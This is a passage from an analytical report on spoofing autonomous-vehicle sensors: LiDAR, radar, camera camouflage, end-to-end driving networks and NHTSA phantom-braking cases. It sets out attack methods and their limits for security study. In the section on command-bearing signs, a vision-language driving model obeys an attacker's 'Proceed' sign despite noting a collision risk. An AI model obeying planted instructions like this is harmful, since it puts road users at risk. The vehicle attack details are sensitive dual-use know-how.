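|---|---|---|---|---|
| False wall | 60 km/h | person | older | about 1,000 false points at 20 to 30 m |
| Hidden pedestrian | 60 km/h | person | newer, random timing | missed at least 96% of the time down to 20 m |
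| Hidden pedestrian | 60 km/h | person | newer, coded pulses | missed 100% of the time down to 40 m |
| False wall | 15 km/h | Autoware.AI | older | vehicle stopped |
| Hidden inflatable car | 5 km/h | Autoware.AI | older | vehicle drove into it |

#### False objects

The fast test with a false wall is the closest to the highway claim. The number of false points averaged 248 when the wall was 50 to 60 metres from the car and peaked at 1,016 between 20 and 30 metres. The researchers argue that hard braking would be inevitable, since a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop. But they counted points, not detections, so the test doesn't show that a detector would have reported the wall or that a tracker would have kept it.

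On a highway, the attack would do far more harm at 55 metres than at 25 metres, even though the LiDAR recorded only a quarter as many false points at the longer distance. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it detects the false wall. If it detects the wall 25 metres away, it slows by about 27 km/h before reaching the wall's position. If it detects the wall 55 metres away, it slows by about 92 km/h and almost stops.

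In the test at 15 km/h, a small autonomous vehicle running Autoware.AI stopped for the false wall and stayed there until the attack ended. This is direct evidence that a phantom object can stop a vehicle under software control. However, the software found obstacles by grouping LiDAR points that were close together and didn't use a neural network. The test also used a research vehicle with an older LiDAR, so the result doesn't show that a production robotaxi would stop too.

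#### Hidden objects

On newer sensors, removing a real object from LiDAR data was easier than adding a false one. An attacker who wants to fake a car has to put points in the right places, while hiding a real car only requires moving its points out of place. An attacker can do this by flooding the sensor with pulses, and randomizing the sensor's timing gives little protection because the attacker's pulses don't need to arrive at a particular moment.

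Pulse coding seemed a better defence in the earlier team's driving simulations, where it prevented every collision in the removal tests. The car crashed every time with the other sensors if the attack began at least 18 metres from the obstacle. Sato and colleagues later used an improved method to remove 96 percent of the points in the target area from the same pulse-coded sensor while it was stationary.

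The close-range results of their moving test with coded pulses are harder to interpret, because the detector often missed the pedestrian even without an attack. At 20 to 30 metres, it missed the pedestrian 50 percent of the time under attack and 51 percent of the time without one, so the attack had no visible effect. The effect was clear beyond 50 metres, where the detector normally found the pedestrian every time.

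None of this creates a phantom, although a hidden pedestrian is more dangerous than most false objects. Sato and colleagues note that the flooding leaves a distinctive pattern of random points that software should be able to detect, and suggest that the car could then slow down. This would make a collision less likely, but it would also let an attacker slow the car without creating a false object.

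### Electromagnetic interference

An attacker can also disturb a LiDAR's electronics with radio waves. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried this on five LiDARs and removed real points from all of them. They injected false points in the shape of a pedestrian into two of them. On the VLP-16, they produced more than 16,000 points, which formed a wall almost all the way around the sensor.

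The paper lists the other LiDAR that showed the false pedestrian as a model with random timing. This LiDAR may therefore be an exception to the finding that random timing prevents an attacker from drawing a chosen shape.

The main limitation is range, since removal worked from at most 5.5 metres away. The antenna didn't have to point exactly at the LiDAR. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 5.5 metres in less than a fifth of a second, so an attacker at the roadside would have time to affect about two LiDAR scans. An attacker driving alongside could stay in range for longer.

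Jin and colleagues tested moving cars only below 10 km/h, and only to hide real objects. A car following close to the target hid itself from the detector in 87 percent of frames, and a parked attacker hid a car in 84 percent. These tests provide no evidence that radio interference can keep a false object in place in front of a moving car.

Weaker interference shifted the measured distances by up to 10 centimetres. In simulated tests, this shift had little effect on five detectors, and those that also used a camera were generally the least affected.

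### A false radar echo needs the right speed

Radar measures an object's speed from the frequency of its echo, so a false echo needs the right frequency as well as the right delay. For a stationary phantom in front of a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the frequency has to indicate a closing speed of 30 metres per second, and the delay has to shrink by 200 nanoseconds every second. If the two are inconsistent, the radar reports an object whose speed doesn't match its change in position, and tracking software could reject it.

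Radar can also be spoofed. Sato and colleagues cite a 2019 attack that falsified the distance measured by a millimetre-wave radar, the kind used in cars. But neither their road tests nor the PhantomLiDAR tests included a false radar object to match the one in the LiDAR data. A car that also requires radar to confirm an obstacle would be harder to fool than any of the vehicles in those tests.

### "Cross-Modal Phantom"

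In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) propose projecting an infrared pattern for the camera while injecting matching points into the LiDAR, so that both sensors report the same false object. They describe their results as the first quantitative evidence that such false agreement can defeat sensor fusion.

Khan and Hasan ran the experiment entirely on a computer. They edited 400 scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, adding a false car to half of them and a false pedestrian to the other half, 20 to 40 metres ahead. In each scene they pasted a picture into the camera image and a cluster of points into the LiDAR data at the matching position. The detector reported 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5 percent), including 88 percent of the cars and 83 percent of the pedestrians.

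The pedestrian result depends heavily on the confidence threshold. A detection counted if its confidence score was above 0.5, and the median score for the successful phantom pedestrians was 0.56. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would have eliminated more than half of them.

The detector, PointPillars, is a bigger problem. It normally takes only LiDAR points as input, and Sun and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both class it as LiDAR-only. Khan and Hasan describe attaching information from the camera image to each LiDAR point before PointPillars processes it. This is possible, but the results don't show how much the image contributed.

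LiDAR points alone could explain the whole effect. When Sun and colleagues inserted their two laser-made patterns into KITTI recordings, PointPillars detected a car 98 percent of the time without any false camera image. Khan and Hasan had an easier task because they copied their phantoms from real cars and pedestrians elsewhere in the dataset, and a good detector should recognise those points.

To show that the attack defeats fusion, the same 400 scenes would have to be run in at least three other versions:

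- with only the false LiDAR points
- with only the false picture
- with both, but in different places

If the detector reported far fewer phantoms in all three versions, that would mean the agreement between the sensors fooled it. If the LiDAR points alone also achieved about 85 percent, the picture would be irrelevant. Khan and Hasan report no such comparison, so their experiment shows that a detector accepts realistic false data, but it doesn't show that false agreement defeats fusion.

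### What a coordinated attacker has to align

Khan and Hasan acknowledge that they didn't build the physical attack, and name it as the next step. Their description of the attack shows how much has to match on a real road:

- The false picture and the false points have to be in the same place. With the lens from the earlier examples, a car 1.8 metres wide is 60 pixels wide at 60 metres. If the LiDAR points are 1.8 metres too far to one side, they miss the pictured car completely.
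- The timing has to be right on two scales. Each laser pulse has to arrive within a few nanoseconds of the right moment, and the picture and the points have to reach the fusion software in the same cycle. The LiDAR used for KITTI takes 100 milliseconds per scan, in which a car at highway speed travels 3 metres.
- Both signals have to follow the car's motion. As a car travelling at 30 metres per second approaches a stationary phantom, the picture has to grow from 60 to 120 pixels in one second while the LiDAR distance falls from 60 to 30 metres.
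- The attacker has to know the car's calibration, meaning the exact position and angle of the camera relative to the LiDAR. An error of one degree shifts the points by 35 pixels in the image, more than half the width of the phantom car at 60 metres.

Khan and Hasan assume that an attacker can estimate the calibration by observing the car or studying its software. An attacker could also learn it by buying the same model, if it is on public sale.

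Each signal also has to work in road conditions. The infrared attacks that researchers have tested on cameras worked only at night or in dim light. If the false camera image and the false LiDAR points each succeeded in 80 percent of frames, independently of each other, both would succeed in only 64 percent. A tracker might still confirm the phantom at that rate, but adding a false radar signal with the same independent success rate would lower the share of frames in which all the signals succeed to 51 percent.

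Hallyburton and colleagues avoided most of this coordination by placing false LiDAR points in line with a real car, which the camera already detected. The false picture is useful only against a car that requires its camera to confirm an object before braking. An attacker may not need to fool the camera if the car brakes for any solid object that its LiDAR reports, as the Autoware.AI vehicle did.

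## Cars with no second sensor or no list of objects

Tesla's newer cars rely on cameras alone, so no other type of sensor can rule out a phantom object that fools the camera software. For these cars, the fifth premise depends on whether images from other cameras, or from a moment earlier, can rule it out. Some newer systems plan a path without first listing objects, so it is less clear what accepting a phantom would mean for them.

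### What cameras can check on their own

A camera-only car has several cameras whose views partly overlap, and its software often merges their images into one map seen from above. The map is a grid of cells around the car, which a neural network commonly fills in one of two ways. It can estimate how far away the contents of each pixel are and assign them to the matching cell, or it can start from a cell and look up the pixels where an object in that cell would appear. Other parts of the network then use the map to detect vehicles or plan a path.

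Tesla has used networks that predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, regardless of what occupies them. A car with these predictions can brake for something it can't label. According to Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said in 2022 that they helped Autopilot prevent about 40 crashes a day in which drivers had floored the accelerator instead of braking.

The software can also use earlier images. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of notes on a talk Elluswamy gave in October 2025, lists 30 seconds of video from seven cameras among the inputs to Tesla's network.

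A second camera can expose a false image that reaches only one lens, such as the lens flare in *GhostImage*, or a picture that looks right from only one position. For example, the false car painted flat on the road is designed to look 1 metre high to a camera 1.5 metres up, with its lower edge 8 metres away and its upper edge 24 metres away. In a second camera half a metre to the side, with the usual 2,000-pixel lens, the lower edge shifts by 125 pixels and the upper edge by only 42, so the false car appears to lean. The back of a real car would shift by nearly the same amount from top to bottom. Memory of earlier frames provides similar evidence, because a moving car views the same spot from many positions.

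A life-size photograph of a car on an upright board passes most of these tests, because every camera records the same picture in the same place and the board is a solid object there. The board normally stands beside the lane rather than in it.

Darkness, glare and fog can also affect all the cameras at once. The same network usually processes all their images, so a pattern that fools it through one camera will often fool it through the others. Memory can prolong the error by keeping a false object in the map after the pattern has stopped working.

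### Camouflage against several cameras at once

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues tested a printed pattern against models that build a map from six cameras, in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (October 2026). The pattern covers a real car and hides it from the software, but does not create a phantom object.

The researchers simulated each scene with and without the car, then adjusted the pattern until the map of the scene with the car looked as much as possible like the map without it. They had to limit the comparison to the area around the car, which filled only about 3 percent of the map, because the pattern had almost no effect when they compared whole maps.

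The researchers designed the pattern on one model, stuck a printed version onto a full-size Audi and photographed it with six cameras. They counted a missing or badly placed box as a miss. Three other models missed the car in an average of 51.18 percent of the cases in which they had detected it with normal paint. The model used for the design missed it in 49.60 percent, so in this test the attack worked at least as well on models the attacker had no access to. The researchers didn't test whether a car would drive into the Audi.

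Overlapping cameras gave little protection because they all recorded the same pattern. Lyu and colleagues didn't try the reverse attack, making an empty part of the map look occupied. An attacker could in principle do this, but would need something to print the pattern on.

The camouflage cut the main model's accuracy score from 0.618 to 0.191, and retraining on 500 simulated images of it restored the score to 0.615. The same retraining raised a smaller version's score only from 0.285 to 0.479, compared with 0.721 for a car with normal paint. Because both models were retrained on this camouflage, they might still miss a car with a new one.

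### The dispute over cameras alone

Elluswamy argues that cameras alone can make self-driving safe, comfortable and affordable, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo contro Tesla*. He says Tesla is proving wrong the experts who have always insisted on LiDAR, radar and detailed maps. In 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, went further and argued that LiDAR and radar can make a car less safe because their data may conflict with the cameras', according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*.

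A conflict between sensors is the main way a car could discover that an object is a phantom, and removing the other sensors takes away this check without removing the phantom. Musk is right, though, that designers have to decide which sensor to trust when they disagree.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says the safety of camera-only systems levels off too early for full autonomy, though he accepts that people drive with their eyes alone (TechRadar, *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*).

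In October 2026 Musk conceded that detecting objects in low light was one of the main obstacles to running Tesla's robotaxis later at night. Earlier that year he had argued that Tesla's cameras could see at night and in strong glare. The Austin service ran until midnight when it began in June 2025, later closed at 10 pm and now closes at 11 pm, DonanımHaber reports. A projected picture also works best in low light, and for much of the year it is dark long before 11 pm.

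Both companies base their arguments mainly on ordinary driving. Millions of miles without an attacker are weak evidence of how a car will respond when an attacker chooses the place, the light and the picture.

### A phantom without an object

In an end-to-end system, one network turns camera images into a path or driving commands. Tesla's network takes in about 2 billion tokens (small pieces of data), according to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. About 1.5 billion of them come from the cameras, and the rest include maps, sound and the car's motion. The network outputs two tokens, for steering and acceleration.

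Most of Tesla's competitors separate perception, planning and control, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Tesla's Elluswamy argues that a single network can learn subtle value judgements from real driving. The notes on his talk list interpretability and safety guarantees among the main challenges. Waymo criticizes pure end-to-end systems on similar grounds, warning that it is hard to understand how they reach a decision. Its software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car can't refresh and try again.

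With no list of objects, the first two grades of acceptance, a detection and a confirmed track, disappear. Only the action is left, so a phantom has to be defined by its effect on the path. Let *P(x)* be the path the network plans for images *x* of an empty road, *a* the attacker's change to the scene and *o* a real obstacle. The network treats the attack as a phantom obstacle if:

*P(x + a) ≈ P(x + o)*, and both differ clearly from *P(x)*

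If *P(x + a)* differs from both other paths, the attack has disturbed the driving without imitating an obstacle. A tester needs all three paths to tell these cases apart.

If a system has an object list, researchers can study it more directly by changing the list. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this with live data from an Audi Q8 in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*. They altered the 97 numbers that described the car, the lane and up to ten nearby road users, and the end of the predicted path moved by up to about 8 metres. The Audi didn't follow these paths. The attack required full access to the model and the list, so it isn't evidence that a picture beside the road could shift the path in the same way.

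### Black-box attacks in a simulator

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the driving simulator CARLA. Both systems also use LiDAR, which the researchers did not tamper with. The attacker could not query the systems or see inside them, but could design the attack on a substitute model.

The researchers simulated three attacks. The first blurred the pictures, as sound can do. The second added coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference. The third added "ghost objects", faint patterns designed to make an object detector report things that aren't there, and changed no pixel value by more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

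Each drive covered the same 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation (such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light). The table shows the scores for the strongest version of each attack. Every 11th frame is about twice a second.

| Attack | Frames attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
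|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | all | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur | every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Interference | all | 0.3 | 60 |
| Interference | every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |
| Ghost objects | all | 5.4 | 50 |
| Ghost objects | every 11th | 60 | 42 |

These failures occurred even when the LiDAR data was untouched, and even when the attack altered only one of every eleven frames. Interfuser, which has a built-in safety controller, usually lost less performance than Transfuser. But the controller also made Interfuser drive slowly and stop needlessly, and Interfuser ran out of time even on the drive without an attack.

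The individual scores are not very reliable, because one route is too little to separate the effect of an attack from chance. A single collision can lower a perfect score to 60, and Interfuser scored higher under one interference attack than without any.

The breakdown of the ghost-object score also makes the result look less like a phantom. Transfuser scored 5.4 because it hit vehicles five times and ran one red light (100 × 0.6⁵ × 0.7). It still completed the whole route, as it did in five of its six ghost-object tests. A car that accepted phantom obstacles would probably brake for them, but this one kept going and hit real vehicles. It may also have braked needlessly, which the scores don't measure. By the definition above, the study is evidence that the attack disturbed the car's driving, but not that the car accepted a phantom.

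The ghost-object attack also requires changing the image data inside the car. Nobody showed a printed or projected version to a camera.

#### Detecting the attack

Sahu and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise attacked images. It compares three overlapping camera views with each other and with the previous frame, and takes 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 without an attack.

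By the rule of thumb used earlier, zero false alarms in 1,780 samples are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.17 percent. At 20 frames per second, that rate would produce about two false alarms a minute. The researchers had also trained the detector on the same three attacks and assumed the attacker didn't know about it. The detector would probably struggle with a photograph of a car on a board, because the photograph looks consistent from every camera and in every frame.

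The researchers suggest that a car could respond to an alarm by stopping safely. An attacker could then set off this alarm on purpose, as with the alarm for LiDAR flooding.

### A screen that steers the car behind it

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) changed a car's route without creating a false obstacle. The attacker's vehicle drives ahead of the target car and displays patterns on a rear screen that make the car's network steer left, steer right or go straight. A camera on the attacker's vehicle monitors the car's response, and software changes the pattern to correct that response.

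In CARLA, the attack led the target to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes, with the same result for two driving models, SimLingo and TCP. The researchers had access to the models' weights, so these were not black-box attacks. In a small transfer test over four routes, they designed patterns on one version of TCP and tried them on two others. The targets followed 79 to 100 percent of the attacker's route.

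Heavy rain stopped the attack in two of 14 combinations of weather and light, and reflected evening sun stopped it in one more. A filter that smooths sharply contrasting areas reduced successful hijackings from 13 out of 14 to 9.

The only physical test used a toy-size car indoors, with a phone as the screen. The left-turn pattern moved the steering to an average of 20.5 degrees left, compared with almost straight ahead without a pattern. In simulation, the attacker stayed about 12 metres in front, which would be a gap of 0.4 seconds at a highway speed of 30 metres per second.

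LiDAR could not expose this attack by finding empty space, because the vehicle carrying the screen is real and is where it appears to be. Comparing the self-driving car's position with its planned route would be a better check. Sun, Li and colleagues suggest combining maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors for this.

### Signs that give orders

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in words. Such a model can read a sign and follow it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used this ability to attack DriveLM, a system that prompts a model with questions about six camera images and then uses it to choose an action.

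The attack is black-box. Another language model proposes short commands, and the attacker tests them on the target model and keeps those that work. An optimiser then chooses the wording and colours together. Both affect whether the attack succeeds. In one scene with pedestrians crossing, a "Proceed" sign failed in one set of colours and worked in another.

With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, DriveLM chose the attacker's action for 81.8 percent of the images used to design the signs and 81.9 percent of new images. With InternVL, a smaller open model, it did so for 54.7 and 51.3 percent, but it also chose that action about 30 percent of the time without a sign. The researchers added the signs digitally to recorded street scenes, so the test involved no actual driving.

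They also printed signs for a small robot car that was supposed to stop behind another robot. GPT-4o issued a command to proceed in 87.8 percent of cases when the sign was on the robot ahead, 92.5 percent when the sign stood to the side, and 4.3 percent when there was no sign.

In one example, GPT-4o described the robot ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

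For that reason, the defences against phantom objects don't help much. LiDAR can confirm that the sign is solid, and a second camera will read the same words. The car needs to judge whether an instruction is appropriate and whether it should obey whoever put it there. It can't ignore all text, because road workers also hold up signs that drivers have to follow.

On a highway, a sign with a command to stop could have the same effect as a phantom obstacle, but it would have to be large. If a model needs letters 10 pixels high, then with the usual lens the letters must be 25 centimetres high at 50 metres. Burbano and colleagues used general-purpose models without extra training for driving and did not test a production car.

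## Braking for nothing on a highway: consequences and the record so far

The sixth premise is that the car acts dangerously once it has accepted a phantom. On a highway, most of the danger is of being hit from behind. A car that brakes in a straight line has nothing ahead to hit, but the driver following it has no reason to expect a stop.

### How much room the driver behind needs

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) brakes at 8 m/s², which is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. It stops after 3.75 seconds and 30²/(2 × 8), or about 56 metres. A driver following at the same speed reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard. Both cars need about 56 metres to stop once they brake, so the gap between them shrinks by the 45 metres that the second car covers before its driver reacts.

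A driver who keeps a two-second gap starts 60 metres back and stops with 15 metres to spare. A driver with a one-second gap starts 30 metres back and hits the first car after 3.25 seconds, at a closing speed of 12 metres per second (43 km/h).

A short-lived phantom does much less harm. If the first car brakes briefly and then holds its new speed, and the second driver does the same 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the reaction time.

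| Braking at 8 m/s² for | Speed lost | Room lost behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s (14 km/h) | 6 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s (29 km/h) | 12 m |
| 2.5 s | 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 30 m |
| 3.75 s (full stop) | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 45 m |

An attacker needs about 2.5 seconds of full braking to cause a collision with a driver one second behind. The false detections may not have to last that long. A tracker that deletes an object only after 60 missed frames can turn half a second of false detections into a phantom that lasts 2.3 seconds, and full braking for that long closes nearly 28 of the 30 metres between the cars.

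A loaded lorry following the car would need a larger gap. It would travel 45 metres before its driver reacted and another 90 metres while braking at 5 m/s². To avoid a collision, it would have to be 79 metres, or 2.6 seconds, behind the car when the car began to brake.

### How cars hold back

Designers can limit how hard a car brakes when a detection is uncertain. Suppose the cruise control can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², a typical limit at highway speed. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at up to 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 7 metres, even if the car in front brakes to a stop.

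Automatic emergency braking can't work with such a low limit, because its job is to brake hard just before a collision, so designers instead restrict when it may act. If the system waits until avoiding an obstacle would require braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s starts braking 64 metres away, about 2.1 seconds from impact at that speed. A phantom that has disappeared by then causes no emergency braking.

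A driverless car's planner can also slow gently while it waits for better evidence.

All of these limits also delay the response to real obstacles. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has estimated that its emergency-braking standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. A carmaker whose cars ignore doubtful objects loses some of that benefit.

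### What the rules require

The text of the US standard, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, includes two tests for false activation. Both take place at 80 km/h in daylight:

- The car drives towards a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over trenches.
- The car drives between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart.

In either test, the system must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to whatever braking the driver is doing. The steel plate is included because older radar can receive much the same echo from it as from a stopped car. Neither test includes a picture of a vehicle, a projection or any other attempt to deceive the sensors, so a car could pass both and still brake for a photograph.

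The test conditions also exclude many of the situations drivers complain about. During a test, the car must not pass under bridges, gantries or overhead signs, or drive towards a low sun.

The standard will apply only to cars built from September 2029, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying that date to September 2031 for large makers. Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that automatic emergency braking systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

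Carmakers have a different complaint, which bears directly on phantom braking. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in early 2025 to block the rule, objecting to the requirement that cars avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h. Its head, John Bozzella, says the present standard would make cars brake unpredictably, Boursorama reports. The group has an interest in a weaker rule, but the concern is plausible, because avoiding a collision at a higher speed requires a car to start braking when the obstacle is farther away and the evidence for it is poorer.

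UN Regulation No. 152, which the European Union and many other countries apply to cars and vans, is more general. Makers must design the system to avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent, and must demonstrate this to the authority that approves the car. Like the American tests, this requirement covers ordinary traffic, not attacks.

### Phantom braking without an attacker

Production cars already brake for obstacles that aren't there, without anyone trying to fool them. Drivers call this phantom braking. NHTSA has opened several investigations into it, and the table lists the five largest of those described here. Each report count combines complaints to NHTSA with reports from the carmaker, minus duplicates.

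| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Crashes | Latest step on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | closed in June 2026 without action |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–22 | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | engineering analysis since April 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | engineering analysis since January 2025 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2018–19 | 156,376 | 264 | 2 | engineering analysis of the 2019 model since December 2024 |
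| Freightliner and Western Star lorries, 2017–22 | about 250,000 | 347 | 24 | engineering analysis, still active in November 2026 |

NHTSA has to complete an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall (Carrier Management, 2024). The figure of 2,876 Honda reports comes from the same source, which calls them all consumer complaints. They probably include reports from Honda itself, because NHTSA counted only 1,294 complaints from consumers.

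#### Tesla

The Tesla case is the closest to a phantom that only a camera detects. NHTSA's investigation initially covered an estimated 416,000 cars (NHTSA, 2022). Drivers typically described their cars slowing by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many said it happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. In its closing summary, NHTSA (2026) noted that some of Tesla's data were consistent with the company's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

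The braking came from cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and was separate from emergency braking. Drivers usually cancelled it by pressing the accelerator. None of the cars stopped completely or left their lane.

The arithmetic above helps to explain why 25,900 reports included no crashes. When a car slows by 20 mph, a following driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds loses about 13 metres of room, less than half of a one-second gap.

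Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 that targeted the problem. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity may explain part of the decline, because NHTSA found that complaints coincided with news coverage, a recall and the opening of the investigation. NHTSA closed the investigation because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

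#### Honda

Honda told NHTSA that some customers may have misunderstood how the emergency braking works. Many owners said their dealers couldn't reproduce the fault or had called it normal. In the Insight and Passport investigation, Honda gave the same explanation and owners made the same complaints about dealers, according to NHTSA (2025).

In July 2026 Honda's US recall manager told dealers that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration in some 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs (Blank, 2026, *Product Update*). A week later Honda issued a revised bulletin, in which it described the new software as a way to "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how strongly the car slows down (Honda, 2026, *Product Update*). The update shows that software controlled at least part of the deceleration.

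Honda also won a class action over the same models after more than eight years. It conceded in court that the system wasn't flawless but argued that this did not make it defective, and the jury agreed, Carscoops reports.

One unverified complaint describes a phantom that returns at the same place, which would interest an attacker. The owner of a 2021 Accord, a year too new for the update, wrote in March 2026 that the car braked suddenly under two particular bridges, each of which cast a dark shadow on the road. At one of them, the car behind almost hit the Accord (vindecoder.site, *NHTSA ODI #11721817*, 2026).

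#### Lorries and smaller cases

The lorries have the worst record, with about 7 percent of their reports involving a crash, compared with 1.6 percent for the CR-V and Accord. NHTSA also lists one incident involving a death. People are more likely to report braking that ended in a crash, so these percentages don't measure the risk per false stop. The difference still fits the arithmetic, since some of the lorries stopped completely in their lane, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, while the Teslas only slowed.

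Trucking Dive reports that several lorry drivers said the braking started as they approached bridges and overhead signs. In comments on a proposed rule for heavy vehicles, others blamed the shadows of overpasses, or guardrails on a bend. In April 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, asked the maker for more information in *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026).

NHTSA (2024) closed its preliminary investigation of Volkswagen in December 2024 to move the 2019 model to an engineering analysis, according to CarComplaints' *Volkswagen Preliminary Evaluation PE23017*. Eight of the 264 reports alleged an injury. In a sixth investigation, into the 2023 Fisker Ocean, NHTSA found more than 20 reports. It closed that investigation without further action after Fisker, which had gone bankrupt, gave incomplete answers, according to The Brake Report.

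### From an accident to an attack

These cases show that a production car can brake at highway speed for an obstacle that isn't there, despite all its checks. The Hondas combine a camera with radar, so a second type of sensor doesn't always prevent false braking. It may even cause it, if the radar mistakes a bridge or a metal sign for a vehicle.

An attacker, however, has to make the error happen at a chosen place and time. If each of the 695,000 Teslas covered 15,000 kilometres a year for four years, a figure used only for illustration, the 25,900 reports would amount to one for every 1.6 million kilometres. Even if owners reported just one event in a hundred, a car would brake for nothing only about once every 16,000 kilometres. An attacker needs it to happen on most passes of one particular spot.

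The Accord complaint suggests that there may be spots where cars brake for nothing at a bridge's shadow. An attacker could look for one and wait there, but its location and which cars braked would depend on the bridge, the sun and the software. Making a similar shadow elsewhere would take an object the size of a bridge deck, or a large patch of dark paint. Nobody knows whether paint would work, because the investigation summaries don't establish which sensor or which stage of the software failed. If radar caused the braking, an attack on an image classifier would not reproduce it.

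Experiments provide better evidence that someone can deliberately cause a car to brake. Researchers slowed a Tesla with a projected pedestrian and triggered emergency braking with a pattern that fooled stereo cameras. They chose the place and moment in both cases, but the speeds were far below highway speeds.

### No confirmed attack on a public road

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone maliciously using a phantom object against a car on a public road. None of the investigation summaries above attributes the braking to an attacker. The closest cases are demonstrations, such as the stop-sign T-shirt that stopped Waymo robotaxis in Arizona and the researchers' own drives with a projector.

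The absence of reported attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the records are poorly suited to revealing one. A crash database contains only crashes, so it would include none of the 25,900 Tesla reports. NHTSA's investigation summaries count incidents, crashes, injuries and deaths, but have no entry for suspected interference. When a phantom object leads to a rear-end collision, the police will usually blame the driver behind for following too closely.

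The victim may not suspect an attack either. A driver who has heard of phantom braking will probably blame a software fault when the car brakes on an empty road. If a projector caused the braking and has since been removed, a dealer will be unable to reproduce it, as Honda's dealers often were.

How much silence proves depends on how many attacks there would have been. If each attack has probability *q* of ending in a public, confirmed report, the chance that *N* attacks leave no such report is:

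*(1 − q)ᴺ*

If each attack has a 1 percent chance of being reported (*q* = 1 percent), the chance that none is reported is 90 percent for ten attacks and 5 percent for 300. The lack of reports so far therefore makes a large campaign unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against a handful of attempts.

Unlike ordinary phantom braking, a campaign of attacks would also affect many cars of one make at one place within a few hours. Manufacturers that collect data from their cars could notice this pattern, and a stored camera recording might show the projected picture. But manufacturers have no general duty to tell the public what they find, and a single attack would be easy to overlook.

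### Would an attacker bother?

Someone who wants to stop a car has easier methods than attacking its image classifier. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this argument about altered stop signs in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. A person who wants a car to miss a sign can cover it or knock it over instead of carefully designing a sticker. Signs also fall over on their own, so a safe car has to cope with missing ones.

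The argument applies even more strongly to phantoms. A mattress or a large box in the lane gives the camera, LiDAR and radar something real to detect. It works without any knowledge of the software, in daylight and at any distance from which a car can detect it. It also stops human drivers. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis simply by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

An attacker may not have to block the lane to make a car stop. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) searches for harmless-looking objects, such as cardboard boxes left beside the road, that make a planner stop when it could safely continue. It reports nine such weaknesses in three planners from open-source driving software. In these attacks, the software detects the boxes correctly, but the planner wrongly decides to stop.

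That result also helps an attacker who uses pictures, because an overcautious planner might stop for a life-size photograph of a car at the roadside even if the software correctly located it outside the lane.

The usual reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that an attacker can aim a projected picture at a single car and, because it leaves nothing behind, do it again the next night. A box stays on the road until somebody removes it, and other drivers will report it to the police. Human drivers mostly ignore a projected picture, so an attacker can also use one to target cars with a particular kind of software, which would help someone trying to extort or discredit the manufacturer.

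A phantom projected at night leaves less evidence than a real object such as a box, but a printed picture leaves about as much. The projector must also work reliably against the target, which no published test has shown at highway speed. A real object is the better choice for someone who only wants to cause a crash. A phantom makes sense only for an attacker who cares about choosing the victim and escaping notice, and who will accept many failures.

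### The driverless record

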